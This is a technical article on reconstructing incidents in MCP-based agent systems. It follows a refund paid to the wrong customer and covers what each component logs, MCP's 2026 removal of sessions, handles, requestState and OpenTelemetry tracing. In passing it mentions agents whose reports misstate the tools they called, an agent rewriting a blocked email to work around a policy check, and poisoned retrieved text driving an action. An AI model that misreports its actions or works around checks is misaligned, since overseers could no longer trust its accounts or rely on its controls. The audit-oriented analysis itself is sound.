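# Where evidence lives in modular agent systems and who can reconstruct an incident

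## How an agent's work is divided among components, and what each one records

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, for example by looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. A business usually writes or buys the application that runs the agent, rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and connects the application to tools that other firms operate. When the agent does something harmful, somebody has to reconstruct the event by establishing from records what happened, in what order, on whose authority and why. Each firm that ran part of the system holds some of those records and deletes them on its own schedule.

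The host application is the program that runs the agent's loop, calls the model and sends out tool calls. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls. Many hosts and tool servers communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard whose current version dates from July 2026. Larger deployments often put a gateway between the host and the tool server to check and route the traffic.

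### A refund to the wrong account

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent. A customer named Dana Reyes, who hasn't logged in, writes in the chat window that an $84 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent refunds a different customer with the same name.

1. The message reaches the host application, which the shop operates. The host combines it with the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the model) and a list of available tools, and sends everything to the model provider.
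2. The model's output is a request to call a tool, `find_account`, with the name "Dana Reyes" as the argument. The provider returns this output to the host and does not contact the tool server itself.
3. The host sends the call through the gateway to a tool server run by the firm that keeps the shop's customer database. The server returns two accounts, 4417 and 4471.
4. The host adds this result to the conversation and sends it all to the provider again. The model picks 4471, which is the wrong one, and requests `open_refund` with that account number and the amount.
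5. This call goes through the gateway to a different tool server, run by a firm that handles returns. The server stores a draft refund and returns a handle, `rf_29`: an identifier that the model passes back in later calls to refer to the stored draft.
6. The model requests `issue_refund`, with `rf_29` as the only argument. The refund server looks up the draft and instructs a payment service to pay $84 to the card on file for account 4471.
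7. The payment service confirms. The confirmation passes back through the refund server, the gateway and the host to the model, which writes that the refund is on its way, and the host displays that sentence to Reyes.

The repeated sending in step 4 is normal. Model providers' interfaces generally keep no memory between calls, so hosts typically include the tool definitions with every model request, as Kearns explains in *MCP in production* (2026). The host must also resend the conversation, so the last request of a run contains nearly the whole run unless the host has trimmed it. In other arrangements, such as OpenAI's tool for calling remote MCP servers on the customer's behalf, the provider does the sending that the shop's host does here.

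A tool server receives little information with each call. In the examples on the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, a call consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) adds required metadata giving the protocol version and what the client can do, along with optional metadata such as the client's name. The call doesn't include the user's prompt or the model's reasoning unless the model copies part of them into an argument, such as a free-text "reason" field.

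The Model Context Protocol deliberately limits what each server can see. Its *Architecture* (2026) page lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it leaves each server with only part of the evidence. The refund server receives account 4471 and cannot detect that 4417 was also a candidate. The database firm, which gave a correct answer, never learns that a refund followed.

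A gateway may receive the entire call but record little of it. MCP requires the host to repeat the method and the tool's name in the headers of the web request, so that a gateway can route the call without reading the body. A gateway that works this way would log that somebody called `issue_refund` at 14:03, but not which refund the call was for. Tool developers can also choose arguments to be copied into the headers, but the protocol's documentation warns against doing this with passwords or personal data, because every relay along the way can read headers.

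| Component | Operator | Receives and normally records | Does not receive | What decides how long the record lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host application | The shop | Customer's messages, system prompt, model output, every tool call and result | Events inside the tool servers and the payment service | The shop's logging settings and deletion rules |
| Model | Model provider | Everything the host sends, plus the model's reasoning and output | Tool activity beyond the results that the host passes on | Provider's policy, the product in use, the contract with the shop |
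| Gateway | The shop or a network supplier | Time, caller, tool name and status; arguments only if it reads the body | Prompt, reasoning, the refund server's dealings with the payment service | Gateway settings or the supplier's terms |
| Customer-records tool server | Database firm | The name "Dana Reyes" and the two accounts it returned | Prompt, reasoning, the refund | The firm's policy and its contract with the shop |
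| Refund tool server | Returns firm | Account 4471, $84, the draft, the handle, the payment confirmation | Prompt, reasoning, the existence of account 4417 | The firm's policy for its logs; a separate expiry time for the draft |
| Payment service | Payment firm | Amount, card, time, the refund server's credential | The customer's request, and any sign that an agent was involved | Accounting rules and the firm's policy |

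The third column shows what a reasonably careful operator would keep, though MCP doesn't require anyone to keep it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems that predates the July revision, lists the lack of a built-in audit trail as a separate threat. The protocol's page on tools recommends that clients (the host's side) log tool usage for auditing. The page's list of duties for servers covers checking inputs, controlling access, limiting call rates and cleaning outputs, but not logging.

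### Logs, state and transcripts

A log is a series of entries that a component writes about its own work for somebody to read later. State is data that the component itself reads back to handle a later request. The draft refund is state, while the line recording that someone opened the draft belongs to a log.

The difference matters as soon as state changes or expires. The call that moved the money contains only `rf_29`, and the account number is in the draft. The Model Context Protocol's tools page suggests that servers state how long a handle remains valid, using the example of a shopping basket that expires after 24 hours of inactivity. If the returns firm's drafts expire the same way, and the firm logged `issue_refund` but not `open_refund`, then two days later its own records no longer connect the handle to account 4471. The customer database can change too. If somebody has since merged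 the two Reyes accounts, repeating the lookup returns a single account and the agent's mistake looks inexplicable.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it. It also recommends separate logs of inputs and outputs for each component, including the model and the code around it.

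The transcript is the host's record of an agent run, including its prompts, model output, tool calls and results. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides this material into inputs (everything the agent gets before it acts), the execution loop, and outputs. A transcript is much better evidence than the agent's own account of what it did. In the refund example, the agent's last message to Reyes is wrong. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), a test environment for tool servers, records protocol messages because agents' reports can omit, rename or mischaracterise the tools they called.

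### What an investigator would ask

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from a case much like the refund, in which an agent emails customer data to someone who should not have it. The next day, people want to know what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask instead where a risk entered, how it spread, why it led to an action and what damage followed. The four questions in the definition of reconstruction cover most of these, and different components hold the answers.

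**What happened?** The payment service's ledger shows that $84 went to a particular card at a particular time. To find the call behind the payment, an investigator needs a refund server log or host transcript that includes the call's arguments. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the returned data, and they class the action as covered but not recoverable. A log line reading "`issue_refund`, success" has the same defect because it omits the arguments.

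The order of events is plain within the transcript, but across firms it depends on six components' clocks and on some way of matching entries. A correlation identifier is a value written into several components' records so that they can be matched. The request ID in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is not one, because a sender may reuse an ID once the earlier request no longer awaits a response, so the shop's host could number a hundred different calls "2" in one day. The protocol also reserves an optional field for a trace identifier, which is better suited to matching records if every component passes it on.

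*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a deployment that lacked such a value. Its agents checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. Internal auditors found that the tool-call logs existed but that nobody could trace them to the decisions they belonged to. The developers fixed this by tying every event to a case identifier. This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, but the same failure can occur wherever two logs lack a shared value, even without an attacker or a bug.

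The order of events also includes failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an email, the agent rewrites it, and a human then approves it. From a record of the final sending alone, an investigator can't tell this sequence from an email that passed the check on the first attempt, or from an agent working around a rule.

The payment service records that the returns firm's credential was valid, and the returns firm records that the shop's was. Only the host has the evidence of whose authority the agent acted on, which consists of the request from Reyes and the rule that applied (say, that refunds under $100 need no human approval). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this pattern, in which every hop carries a valid identity but no chain links the final action back to the human who authorised the task. It cites a 2026 survey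 by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

Records can also misidentify who made a request. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client reports its own name, and the protocol does not verify it. MCP's security guidance also warns about tool servers that forward a caller's access token unchanged to the service behind them. The specification forbids this, partly because the tool server then can't tell its callers apart and the downstream logs may attribute a request to something other than the server that made it.

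The records of the tool servers and the payment service are least helpful for explaining why an agent acted. Li and colleagues point out that an agent may delete the same file because the user wanted it deleted or because the agent retrieved poisoned text, and that a record of the deletion looks the same either way. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore proposes organising audit records around the path of a decision (prompts, retrieved material, tool calls, delegations) instead of the path of a request between services.

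*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists several ways a tool call can cause an incident: the tool malfunctions, or the agent picks the wrong tool, gives it wrong arguments or uses tools in a bad sequence. For the refund, at least three explanations fit the payment record equally well:

- The customer-records server malfunctioned and returned only account 4471.
- The server returned both accounts, and the host's code cut the list to one entry before passing it on.
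- The model received both and chose without asking Reyes for an address.

Telling them apart requires comparing the database firm's log of what it returned with the record of what the model received, which the provider has and the host may have. If the model did receive both accounts, the next thing to examine is its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues rate reasoning traces and model responses as useful for every category of cause they consider, whereas user prompts bear only on the agent's circumstances. They caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

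### Stateless, short-lived and not retained

The word "stateless" can describe at least three largely unrelated facts about a system. People often use it to mean that a component leaves nothing behind.

A protocol is stateless when a server can process each request without relying on information kept from earlier ones. MCP has been stateless since its July 2026 revision removed sessions, which are series of requests that a protocol marks as belonging together. Statelessness doesn't limit what a server may record. The refund server can copy each request and response into a database and keep the copies for ten years without using them to process later requests, and it would still be stateless. Its log entries may even be easier to read individually, since every request has to carry its own protocol version and capabilities.

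An application can keep state even when its protocol is stateless, as the draft behind `rf_29` shows. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) titled part of their announcement "Stateless protocol, stateful applications", and Kearns lists confusing the two as a common trap for people who run tool servers.

Some programs run in short-lived environments, such as containers and serverless functions. A container is a packaged program with its own temporary file system, and a serverless function is code that a cloud company starts when a request arrives and shuts down soon afterwards. If the refund server runs in either and writes its log to the local disk, the log is lost when that environment is removed. OpenAI deletes the data in the containers it hosts for running code when they expire. Operators usually send log entries to storage elsewhere as they arise, but a crash can still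 destroy the last few, which tend to be the ones an investigator wants.

An operator with a policy of not retaining data chooses not to keep records that it could have kept. The retention period is how long an operator keeps data before deleting it. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but some customers have contracts under which it stores no such content. Periods vary widely even within one company. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its most capable models require 30 days of retention, while the transcripts that its compliance service collects from sessions on users' own machines are kept for six years by default. Data that reaches an outside tool server falls under that server's policy, not OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

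If Reyes notices the missing $84 after forty days, a provider with a 30-day limit has probably deleted its copy of the conversation. The draft refund may have expired weeks earlier, but the payment service still has its ledger entry. Anyone trying to find out whether the model had two accounts to choose from would have to rely on the shop's transcript and the database firm's log.

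## The Model Context Protocol's removal of sessions

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions. Each session had connected one host to one tool server under a single identifier, which some server operators used to group their log entries. The release also changed how a server gets an answer from the user partway through a call, and began retiring a feature that let servers send log messages to the host.

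MCP versions take their names from dates. The last version with sessions is 2025-11-25, and the version that removed them is 2026-07-28.

### Sessions and server logs in the older version

The Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) page describes the handshake that began each connection in the older version. The client (the part of the host that talks to a tool server) sent an `initialize` request with the protocol version, the optional features it supported, and its name and version number. The server replied with the same details about itself, the client confirmed, and tool calls could start. The client gave its name only in this handshake, so a server had to look the name up to log it with a later call.

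Under the Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), a server that clients reached over the web could then choose to issue a session identifier. If it did, the client had to return the identifier in the `MCP-Session-Id` header of every later request. The server could end the session at any time, and the client then had to repeat the handshake. Servers that the host runs as programs on its own machine never had session identifiers.

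Servers could also offer a Logging feature, which sent structured log messages to the client, and the client could set a minimum severity. In the refund example, the database firm's server could have sent the shop's host a warning that two accounts matched the name "Dana Reyes". The shop would then have held a log entry that the database firm's software had written about its own work.

### What the new version changed

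The 2026-07-28 version of the Model Context Protocol has no handshake and no session identifier, so each request carries the client's details in its own metadata. The maintainers first approved a rule that these details must include the client's name, then relaxed it. According to an end note in SEP-2575, the proposal that removed the handshake, clients should send their name unless they are configured not to.

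Without sessions, a server that has to remember something between calls now relies on handles such as `rf_29`, which are a convention of tool design and not part of the protocol. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions (SEP-2567), explains that a handle is an ordinary string that appears in a tool's result and later in a tool's arguments, with nothing in the message format to mark it.

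Some tools need an answer before they can finish, such as confirmation that a refund should go ahead. Older servers held a connection open and sent the question through it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the server now ends the request with a reply marked `input_required`. The reply contains the question and may include a `requestState` string, in which the server stores whatever it needs to resume the work. The client collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer and the unchanged `requestState`.

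The maintainers also deprecated Logging. It still works, but new software should not adopt it, and a server must not send log messages for a request that doesn't name a log level. The *Logging* page in the documentation for the protocol's official PHP toolkit gives 28 July 2027 as the earliest removal date. Under the protocol's policy on retiring features, the core maintainers can remove Logging without a further proposal as early as the first version released on or after that day, or they can keep it longer.

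### The maintainers' reasons

Most of the reasons concern the difficulty of running servers. A busy tool server runs as several identical copies, or instances, and a load balancer spreads requests among them. Only the instance that took part in a connection's handshake had that connection's details, so operators had to route each client to the same instance every time or give all instances a shared store. If an instance failed, its sessions were lost. SEP-2575 rejects keeping the handshake as an option because developers would then have to build and test two ways of doing everything.

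Questions to the user had the same problem, but worse. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (SEP-2322; Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026) describes a tool call that reaches instance A, which sends the user a question, but the user's answer goes to instance B. Instance A must then detect that the answer has arrived, possibly after days or months. If the message carries the state, neither instance has to store anything.

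Alexander's argument in SEP-2567 is more relevant to evidence because it is about what a session meant. The specification never settled whether a session was a conversation, a user or a running copy of an application, and clients used sessions differently. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did too until shortly before the proposal. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no clients resumed a session after a disconnection.

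Alexander also objects that a session could hold only one of each thing, so several agents working on one order could not share a shopping cart while using separate browsers. A server could also change its list of tools during a session, so every sub-agent had to fetch every server's list again in case it differed. The new version forbids lists that vary by connection. This makes it easier to establish later which tools an agent could have used, because they depend on what the operator had deployed and what the caller had permission to see. But hosts may now reuse a stored list, and then the server has no record of when a particular agent received it.

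SEP-2577 proposes deprecating Logging in the Model Context Protocol on the grounds that established tools already do the job better and that the feature adds work for every client and server. It rates the security implications of Logging as minimal, but does not mention that a log message sent to the host gives a second firm a copy.

### The refund under both versions

Suppose that under the older version the returns firm attaches the draft refund to the session, so that `issue_refund` needs no arguments. Suppose also that both firms share session data among their instances. The three calls then land on three instances: D1 at the database firm, and R1 and R2 at the returns firm. If everybody logs carefully, these are the entries:

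```
2025-11-25
14:02:41 shop host    to database firm, session d-70c, id 2: find_account "Dana Reyes" -> 4417, 4471
14:02:41 database D1  session d-70c, id 2: find_account "Dana Reyes" -> 4417, 4471
14:02:49 shop host    to returns firm, session r-43e, id 2: open_refund 4471, $84 -> draft opened
14:02:49 returns R1   session r-43e, id 2: open_refund 4471, $84 -> draft opened
14:03:02 shop host    to returns firm, session r-43e, id 3: issue_refund -> paid, ref p-552
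14:03:02 returns R2   session r-43e, id 3: issue_refund -> paid, ref p-552
14:03:02 payment firm returns firm's credential, $84, ref p-552
```

Under the newer version the session identifiers disappear, the client's name appears in every entry at the tool servers, and the draft has a handle:

```
2026-07-28
14:02:41 shop host    to database firm, id 1: find_account "Dana Reyes" -> 4417, 4471
14:02:41 database D1  client shop-agent, id 1: find_account "Dana Reyes" -> 4417, 4471
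14:02:49 shop host    to returns firm, id 1: open_refund 4471, $84 -> rf_29
14:02:49 returns R1   client shop-agent, id 1: open_refund 4471, $84 -> rf_29
14:03:02 shop host    to returns firm, id 2: issue_refund rf_29 -> paid, ref p-552
14:03:02 returns R2   client shop-agent, id 2: issue_refund rf_29 -> paid, ref p-552
14:03:02 payment firm returns firm's credential, $84, ref p-552
```

| Entries to match | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
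| --- | --- | --- |
| `find_account` at the host and at the database firm | Session and request identifiers | No identifier; tool name, argument and time |
| `find_account` at the database firm and `open_refund` at the returns firm | No identifier; account number and time | No identifier; account number and time |
| `open_refund` and `issue_refund` at the returns firm | Session identifier | Handle |
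| `issue_refund` at the host and at the returns firm | Session and request identifiers | Handle |
| `issue_refund` at the returns firm and the payment | Payment reference | Payment reference |

The second row matters most for explaining the mistake, and it is the same in the new version. A session connected one client to one server, so the database firm and the returns firm never shared a session identifier. Under either version, only the shop's host could link the lookup to the refund, unless every firm recorded the optional trace identifier (SEP-414).

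The first row is a real loss. Under the old rules a client could not use the same request number twice in a session, so the session identifier and request number together identified a single message. The new version allows reuse, and Alexander notes that the official Python and TypeScript toolkits count upwards separately for each client object, so a shop that creates a new client for each conversation will send the database firm many requests numbered 1. The argument "Dana Reyes" and the time 14:02:41 are probably enough to find the right entry, but the time alone isn't enough for a tool that takes no arguments and runs fifty times a second.

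The old version's entries are this tidy only if the shop's host keeps one session per conversation. If the host had opened a new session for every call, as ChatGPT did, R2 would have found no draft and the refund would have failed. If it had opened one session in the morning and used it for every customer, an investigator who grouped the returns firm's log by session would find a whole day's refunds in one group. Worse, a call to `issue_refund` without an argument might have paid out another customer's draft, and its log entry would not show whose.

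A dropped connection also leaves different records. Some older servers let a client reconnect and collect the messages it had missed. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) removes this feature, so a client that loses the reply must send the call again under a new request number. Under the protocol's *Streamable HTTP*, the server must treat the closed connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as is practical. By then R2 may already have instructed the payment service. The returns firm's log would then contain `issue_refund` twice, and the repeated `rf_29` is the best sign that both entries concern one refund. An investigator would need the payment ledger to find out whether the money went out twice.

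### Did investigators lose anything?

A session identifier let a server's operator group calls with almost no effort and without any cooperation from the operators of other servers. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, first ran an MCP server without sessions. The server worked well, but the team could no longer tell which clients were making which calls, so it began issuing session identifiers for analytics.

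A May 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol specification also forbids servers from using an open connection, in place of a session, to identify a conversation, because a client may send unrelated requests over the same connection.

The old specification, however, guaranteed much less than this argument assumes. Servers didn't have to issue session identifiers, and local servers could not. Clients had to return any identifier they received, but a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT does NOT echo back mcp-session-id anymore*, reports that ChatGPT had stopped doing so. The software developer evalstate had already advised server authors in October 2025 not to rely on clients to manage sessions. A shared identifier also didn't prove that requests came from the same caller. According to Alexander, the official Python toolkit accepted a session identifier without checking that the request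 came from whoever had started the session.

Alexander supports the removal with a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, which a language model sorted by how they used session identifiers. In 90% of the servers, the application code never referred to a session identifier, and another 6.3% had only standard code for setting up connections. 2.5% stored application data by session. The survey is good evidence that few servers would break, but weaker evidence about logs, since it has no category for servers that used the identifier as Hugging Face did. Alexander acknowledges elsewhere in the proposal that some servers tag their logs this way, and suggests that they switch to the authenticated caller or to a correlation identifier for each request.

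The client's name now comes with each request, unless the client leaves it out. This should reduce Hugging Face's particular difficulty, and it supports the opposite view, that the new version makes records clearer. But the name identifies only the software, so every conversation at the shop arrives as `shop-agent`, whether the customer is Dana Reyes or anyone else.

Handles are the better argument for this view. A session identifier was sent in an HTTP header, outside the conversation, so a transcript could easily omit it. A handle appears in a tool's result and in the arguments of later calls, and Alexander points out that any client that saves its conversations saves the handles too. If the shop had kept its transcripts, it could search them years later for `rf_29` and find the run that created the draft.

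However, a handle groups calls by object, not by task. If a supervisor's agent reopens `rf_29` the next morning, its calls are grouped with those from Reyes's agent in the log. That helps establish what happened to the refund, but the log must also include the caller's identity to distinguish the two agents. Calls that create nothing, such as `find_account`, have no handle. Because the protocol has no marker for handles, log-collection software can't distinguish `rf_29` from any other argument unless somebody configures it to. Alexander leaves such a marker to a future proposal.

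Handles also create a conflict between security and evidence. On a server without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so Alexander recommends long random values with a limited lifetime. An operator who logs these values gives access to everyone who can read the log, but masking them removes the only exact link between the calls. Storing a one-way hash of the handle would keep the link without giving access.

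On balance, sessions were convenient for operators who controlled both ends of the connection but an unreliable record for everyone else. The July version provides better evidence for tools that store something, but leaves operators of read-only tools with less.

### Confirmations and the requestState value

Suppose the returns firm now requires a shop employee to confirm each refund. The first `issue_refund` call, with request number 2, goes to R1. R1 replies with the question "Refund $84 to account 4471?" and a `requestState` value. The employee accepts, and the host repeats the call with request number 3. This call goes to R2, which issues the refund.

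The protocol requires the two request numbers to differ, so they can't link the question to the payment. Here, the handle `rf_29` links them. If a tool has no handles, the server must put its own identifier in `requestState` to connect the two requests, as the list of changes recommends.

The rest of the value could also be useful evidence. To stop an attacker from altering or reusing it, the specification advises servers to include the authenticated caller, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request, such as the method name and a digest of the main parameters. Where tampering could do real damage, the server must also protect the value cryptographically. The host then receives a copy of what amounts to a record, certified by the server, of who asked for what.

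The server determines whether the host can read its copy. The specification permits a method that only detects changes, which leaves the text readable, and one that also encrypts the text. In the maintainers' example, from the Model Context Protocol post announcing the release candidate, the value is plain text in a common encoding, and anyone who decodes it can read a step number and a list of three files. A second article from the Agentic AI Foundation lists encoding, key management and layout among the choices left to implementers. If the returns firm encrypts the value and later discards the key, the shop holds a record that nobody can read. The client must never interpret the value while it is working, and no rule requires either side to keep the value afterwards.

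When a check on the value fails, the official Python toolkit writes the reason to the server's log and does not send it to the client, according to the Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documentation. This is sensible, since the reason might help an attacker. But the shop would then see that the refund was rejected, and only the returns firm would have the explanation.

R2's log is weaker evidence of the employee's approval than it looks. The second call includes the answer but not the wording of the question, which R1 sent in its reply. A firm that logs only completed calls would record "accepted" but not what the employee had accepted. The answer also comes from the shop's software, so the returns firm can't verify that a person gave it unless it sends the employee to its own web page. However, the new version lets servers send questions only in connection with a call, so every confirmation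 belongs to a particular request. The older version only recommended this.

### Who holds the server's log messages

The deprecation of Logging affects local and remote servers differently. The maintainers suggest that a local server write its messages to standard error, the channel on which programs normally report problems. The host starts the local server and can capture that channel, so it can still keep the same messages. For remote servers, the maintainers suggest OpenTelemetry, a standard for collecting operational data, and the server's operator chooses where that data goes. The database firm's warning about two matching accounts would go to the firm's own monitoring system, and the shop would have to ask for it.

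The host loses little, because the old feature delivered little. Servers didn't have to offer it, and their developers chose what to send. The PHP toolkit doesn't send messages below the "warning" level until the client lowers the threshold, and it forwards only the message text. The host still has every request it sent and every result it received. It loses only the occasional message about something inside the server that never appeared in a result. In the refund case, the result of `find_account` already listed both accounts, so a host that kept that result would not need the warning.

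### The Agentic AI Foundation's audit record

Two days after the release, the foundation published *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026), a paper on what the change requires of companies. The paper argues that sessions often did four jobs nobody had designed them to do. Sessions carried the caller's identity from one call to the next, extended permissions granted earlier, grouped the calls of a task, and showed which instance was responsible for unfinished work. Without sessions, a company must do each of these deliberately.

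Nwodo and Garg want a fresh permission decision for every call, based on the chain from the user to the agent to the software that runs it. They warn most strongly against using one broad credential for all callers. This would also make every entry in the records show the same caller. They want servers to check each time that the caller is entitled to use the handle it presents, because otherwise anyone who guesses or copies `rf_29` can issue the refund.

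On audit, they separate traces from audit records. Operators usually keep only a sample of traces, and not for long, so each request should also produce a lasting record of its own. A gateway should record the calls it refuses, because the tool server never sees them. The paper's appendix lists the minimum fields, which the returns firm could fill in for `issue_refund` as follows:

| Field in the paper | Entry at the returns firm |
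| --- | --- |
| Caller identities and the chain of delegation | The shop's credential; the agent and the customer only if the shop sends them |
| Server, method and tool name | Refund server, `tools/call`, `issue_refund` |
| Input parameters, with sensitive values masked | `rf_29` |
| Handles created, read and authorized | `rf_29`, owned by the shop, use permitted |
| Policy decision and its basis | Allowed; the shop may issue refunds that it drafted |
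| Assets and data version | The draft as it stood at 14:03: account 4471, $84 |
| Result status | Paid |
| Trace and correlation identifier | Present if the shop's host sent one |

When the field for assets and data version is filled in, the record still connects the payment to account 4471 after the draft has expired. The first field is much harder to fill in because MCP does not require the shop to tell the returns firm on whose behalf its agent is acting. Reyes had not logged in, so even the shop has only a name typed into a chat window. The list does not specify how long to keep the record or who outside the firm may see it.

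The paper gives advice and doesn't measure what the change did to anyone's records. Its example company, with around 50 server endpoints and 100 tools, is a composite that Nwodo and Garg describe as illustrative, with rounded figures. Their claim that calls within a session were trivially easy to group also fits badly with Alexander's account of clients that opened a new session for every call. The claim probably holds for companies that wrote both the host and the servers. Those companies have the most to gain from the paper's advice to turn on tracing and structured audit records while still on the old version, so that they can compare records from before and after the switch.

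### Adoption since July

The official release post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the main toolkits. That figure covers the whole protocol and had already been reached by release day, so it can't show how many servers have given up sessions. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# toolkits supported the new version immediately, and the Rust toolkit had beta support. Amazon and Cloudflare announced support in their hosting products the same day.

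The post also quotes endorsements, selected by the maintainers, from companies that run MCP servers. Most concern scaling, but two are relevant to record-keeping. Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer, expects the stateless design to make it easier to add analytics to customers' servers, which is the reverse of Hugging Face's experience. Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says its server already ran without sessions, so it could not easily ask users for confirmation. With the new method, it can ask before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. If Supabase logs those questions and answers, it will have a record of approvals, which it previously lacked.

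Alexander's proposal set no deadline for switching. A server that depends on sessions can stay on the older version, and a client that supports both versions will use whichever the server supports. A single agent run may therefore leave session identifiers in one firm's log and only handles in another's.

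## OpenTelemetry and the tracing of tool calls

The two tool servers in the refund example never shared a session identifier, even when the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still had sessions. Distributed tracing can give them a shared identifier. The program that starts a piece of work generates it at random, and every program that takes part writes it into its own records and passes it on. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes formats and software libraries for tracing, including conventions for AI agents and for MCP. Engineers use tracing mainly to learn why a system is slow or failing, which explains most of the gaps an investigator will find.

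### Spans and the traceparent field

A span records one operation, such as a model call. It has a name, a start and end time, a status, and attributes, which are named values such as a tool's name. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of the whole trace and, unless it is the first span, the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it. Software uses the parent identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree.

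For the links to work across programs, each caller has to send the trace's identifier and its own span's identifier along with the call. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a format for this, a single value called `traceparent`. The shop's host might send this one with `issue_refund`:

```
00-5d2f8c41a7e94b03962be1f07c3ad854-d47b19e2806cf53a-01
```

| Part | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
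| `00` | version | The version of the format |
| `5d2f…d854` | trace-id | 16 bytes, preferably random, written as 32 digits; stays the same for the whole trace |
| `d47b…f53a` | parent-id | 8 bytes written as 16 digits; identifies the caller's span and changes at every step |
| `01` | trace-flags | Eight on/off flags, of which only "sampled" is in use: `01` means that the caller may have recorded its span, `00` that it did not |

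The returns firm's server records `d47b19e2806cf53a` as the parent of its own span. Before calling the payment service, it puts its own span's identifier in that position and leaves the trace-id unchanged.

Two optional fields can accompany `traceparent`. `tracestate` holds extra data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds any named values the sender chooses, such as a conversation's identifier. W3C forbids personal data in `traceparent` and `tracestate`, so they can show that several calls belong together but not which customer the calls concern.

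### The refund as a trace

If the shop and the returns firm both have tracing switched on, the last tool call of the refund leaves these spans (identifiers cut to four digits):

```
span  parent  written by   name
a1f0  none    shop host    invoke_agent shop-agent
b2c4  a1f0    shop host      chat (model name)
c3d8  a1f0    shop host      execute_tool issue_refund
d47b  c3d8    shop host        tools/call issue_refund    MCP client
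e59a  d47b    returns R2         tools/call issue_refund  MCP server
f60c  e59a    returns R2           POST                   to payment firm
```

The two earlier tool calls would add similar branches under `a1f0`. Some libraries merge `c3d8` and `d47b` into one span because both describe the host's side of the same call.

The names follow OpenTelemetry's conventions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers `invoke_agent`, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers `chat` and `execute_tool`. For the MCP spans, OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists the protocol-specific attributes, and pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation for a Go library, shows how a program writes them.

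| Span | Main attributes | Use in the refund case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Which version of the agent ran, and in which chat |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.provider.name`, `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.response.id`, token counts | Which model answered, and the number to quote to its provider |
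| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Which of the model's requests the host was carrying out |
| MCP client and server | `mcp.method.name`, `mcp.protocol.version`, `jsonrpc.request.id`, `gen_ai.tool.name` | The two ends of one call |

The `chat` span is the shop's own record of a call it made, so it contains nothing about the provider's internal work. The response ID lets the shop ask the provider for the matching record, if the provider still has it. The provider's name is less dependable, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and some pass them on to other companies' models. OpenTelemetry therefore asks library developers to fill in the name to the best of their library's knowledge.

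With default settings, no attribute connects a tool call to the model output that triggered it. The value in `gen_ai.tool.call.id` also appears in the model's output, but the host records that output only if someone has turned the option on. Otherwise, an investigator has to infer the connection from the order of the spans. A proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes, would make the tool span a child of the model call's span, which would identify the model call that triggered it.

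The MCP attributes listed in June 2026 still included `mcp.session.id`. Calls made under the July version have nothing to put in it.

### What SEP-414 fixed

MCP messages don't always travel over the web. A host communicates with a tool server on its own machine through the program's ordinary input and output, where there are no web headers to hold `traceparent`. Toolkits therefore put the value inside the message, in the `_meta` field (the other metadata is left out here):

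```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "draft": "rf_29" },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-5d2f8c41a7e94b03962be1f07c3ad854-d47b19e2806cf53a-01"
    }
  }
}
```

Keys in `_meta` normally begin with a domain name. SEP-414 exempts `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` from this rule and specifies the W3C formats for their values. According to the Model Context Protocol page on the proposal, without the exemption one toolkit might write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, and another that looked for `traceparent` would lose the trace.

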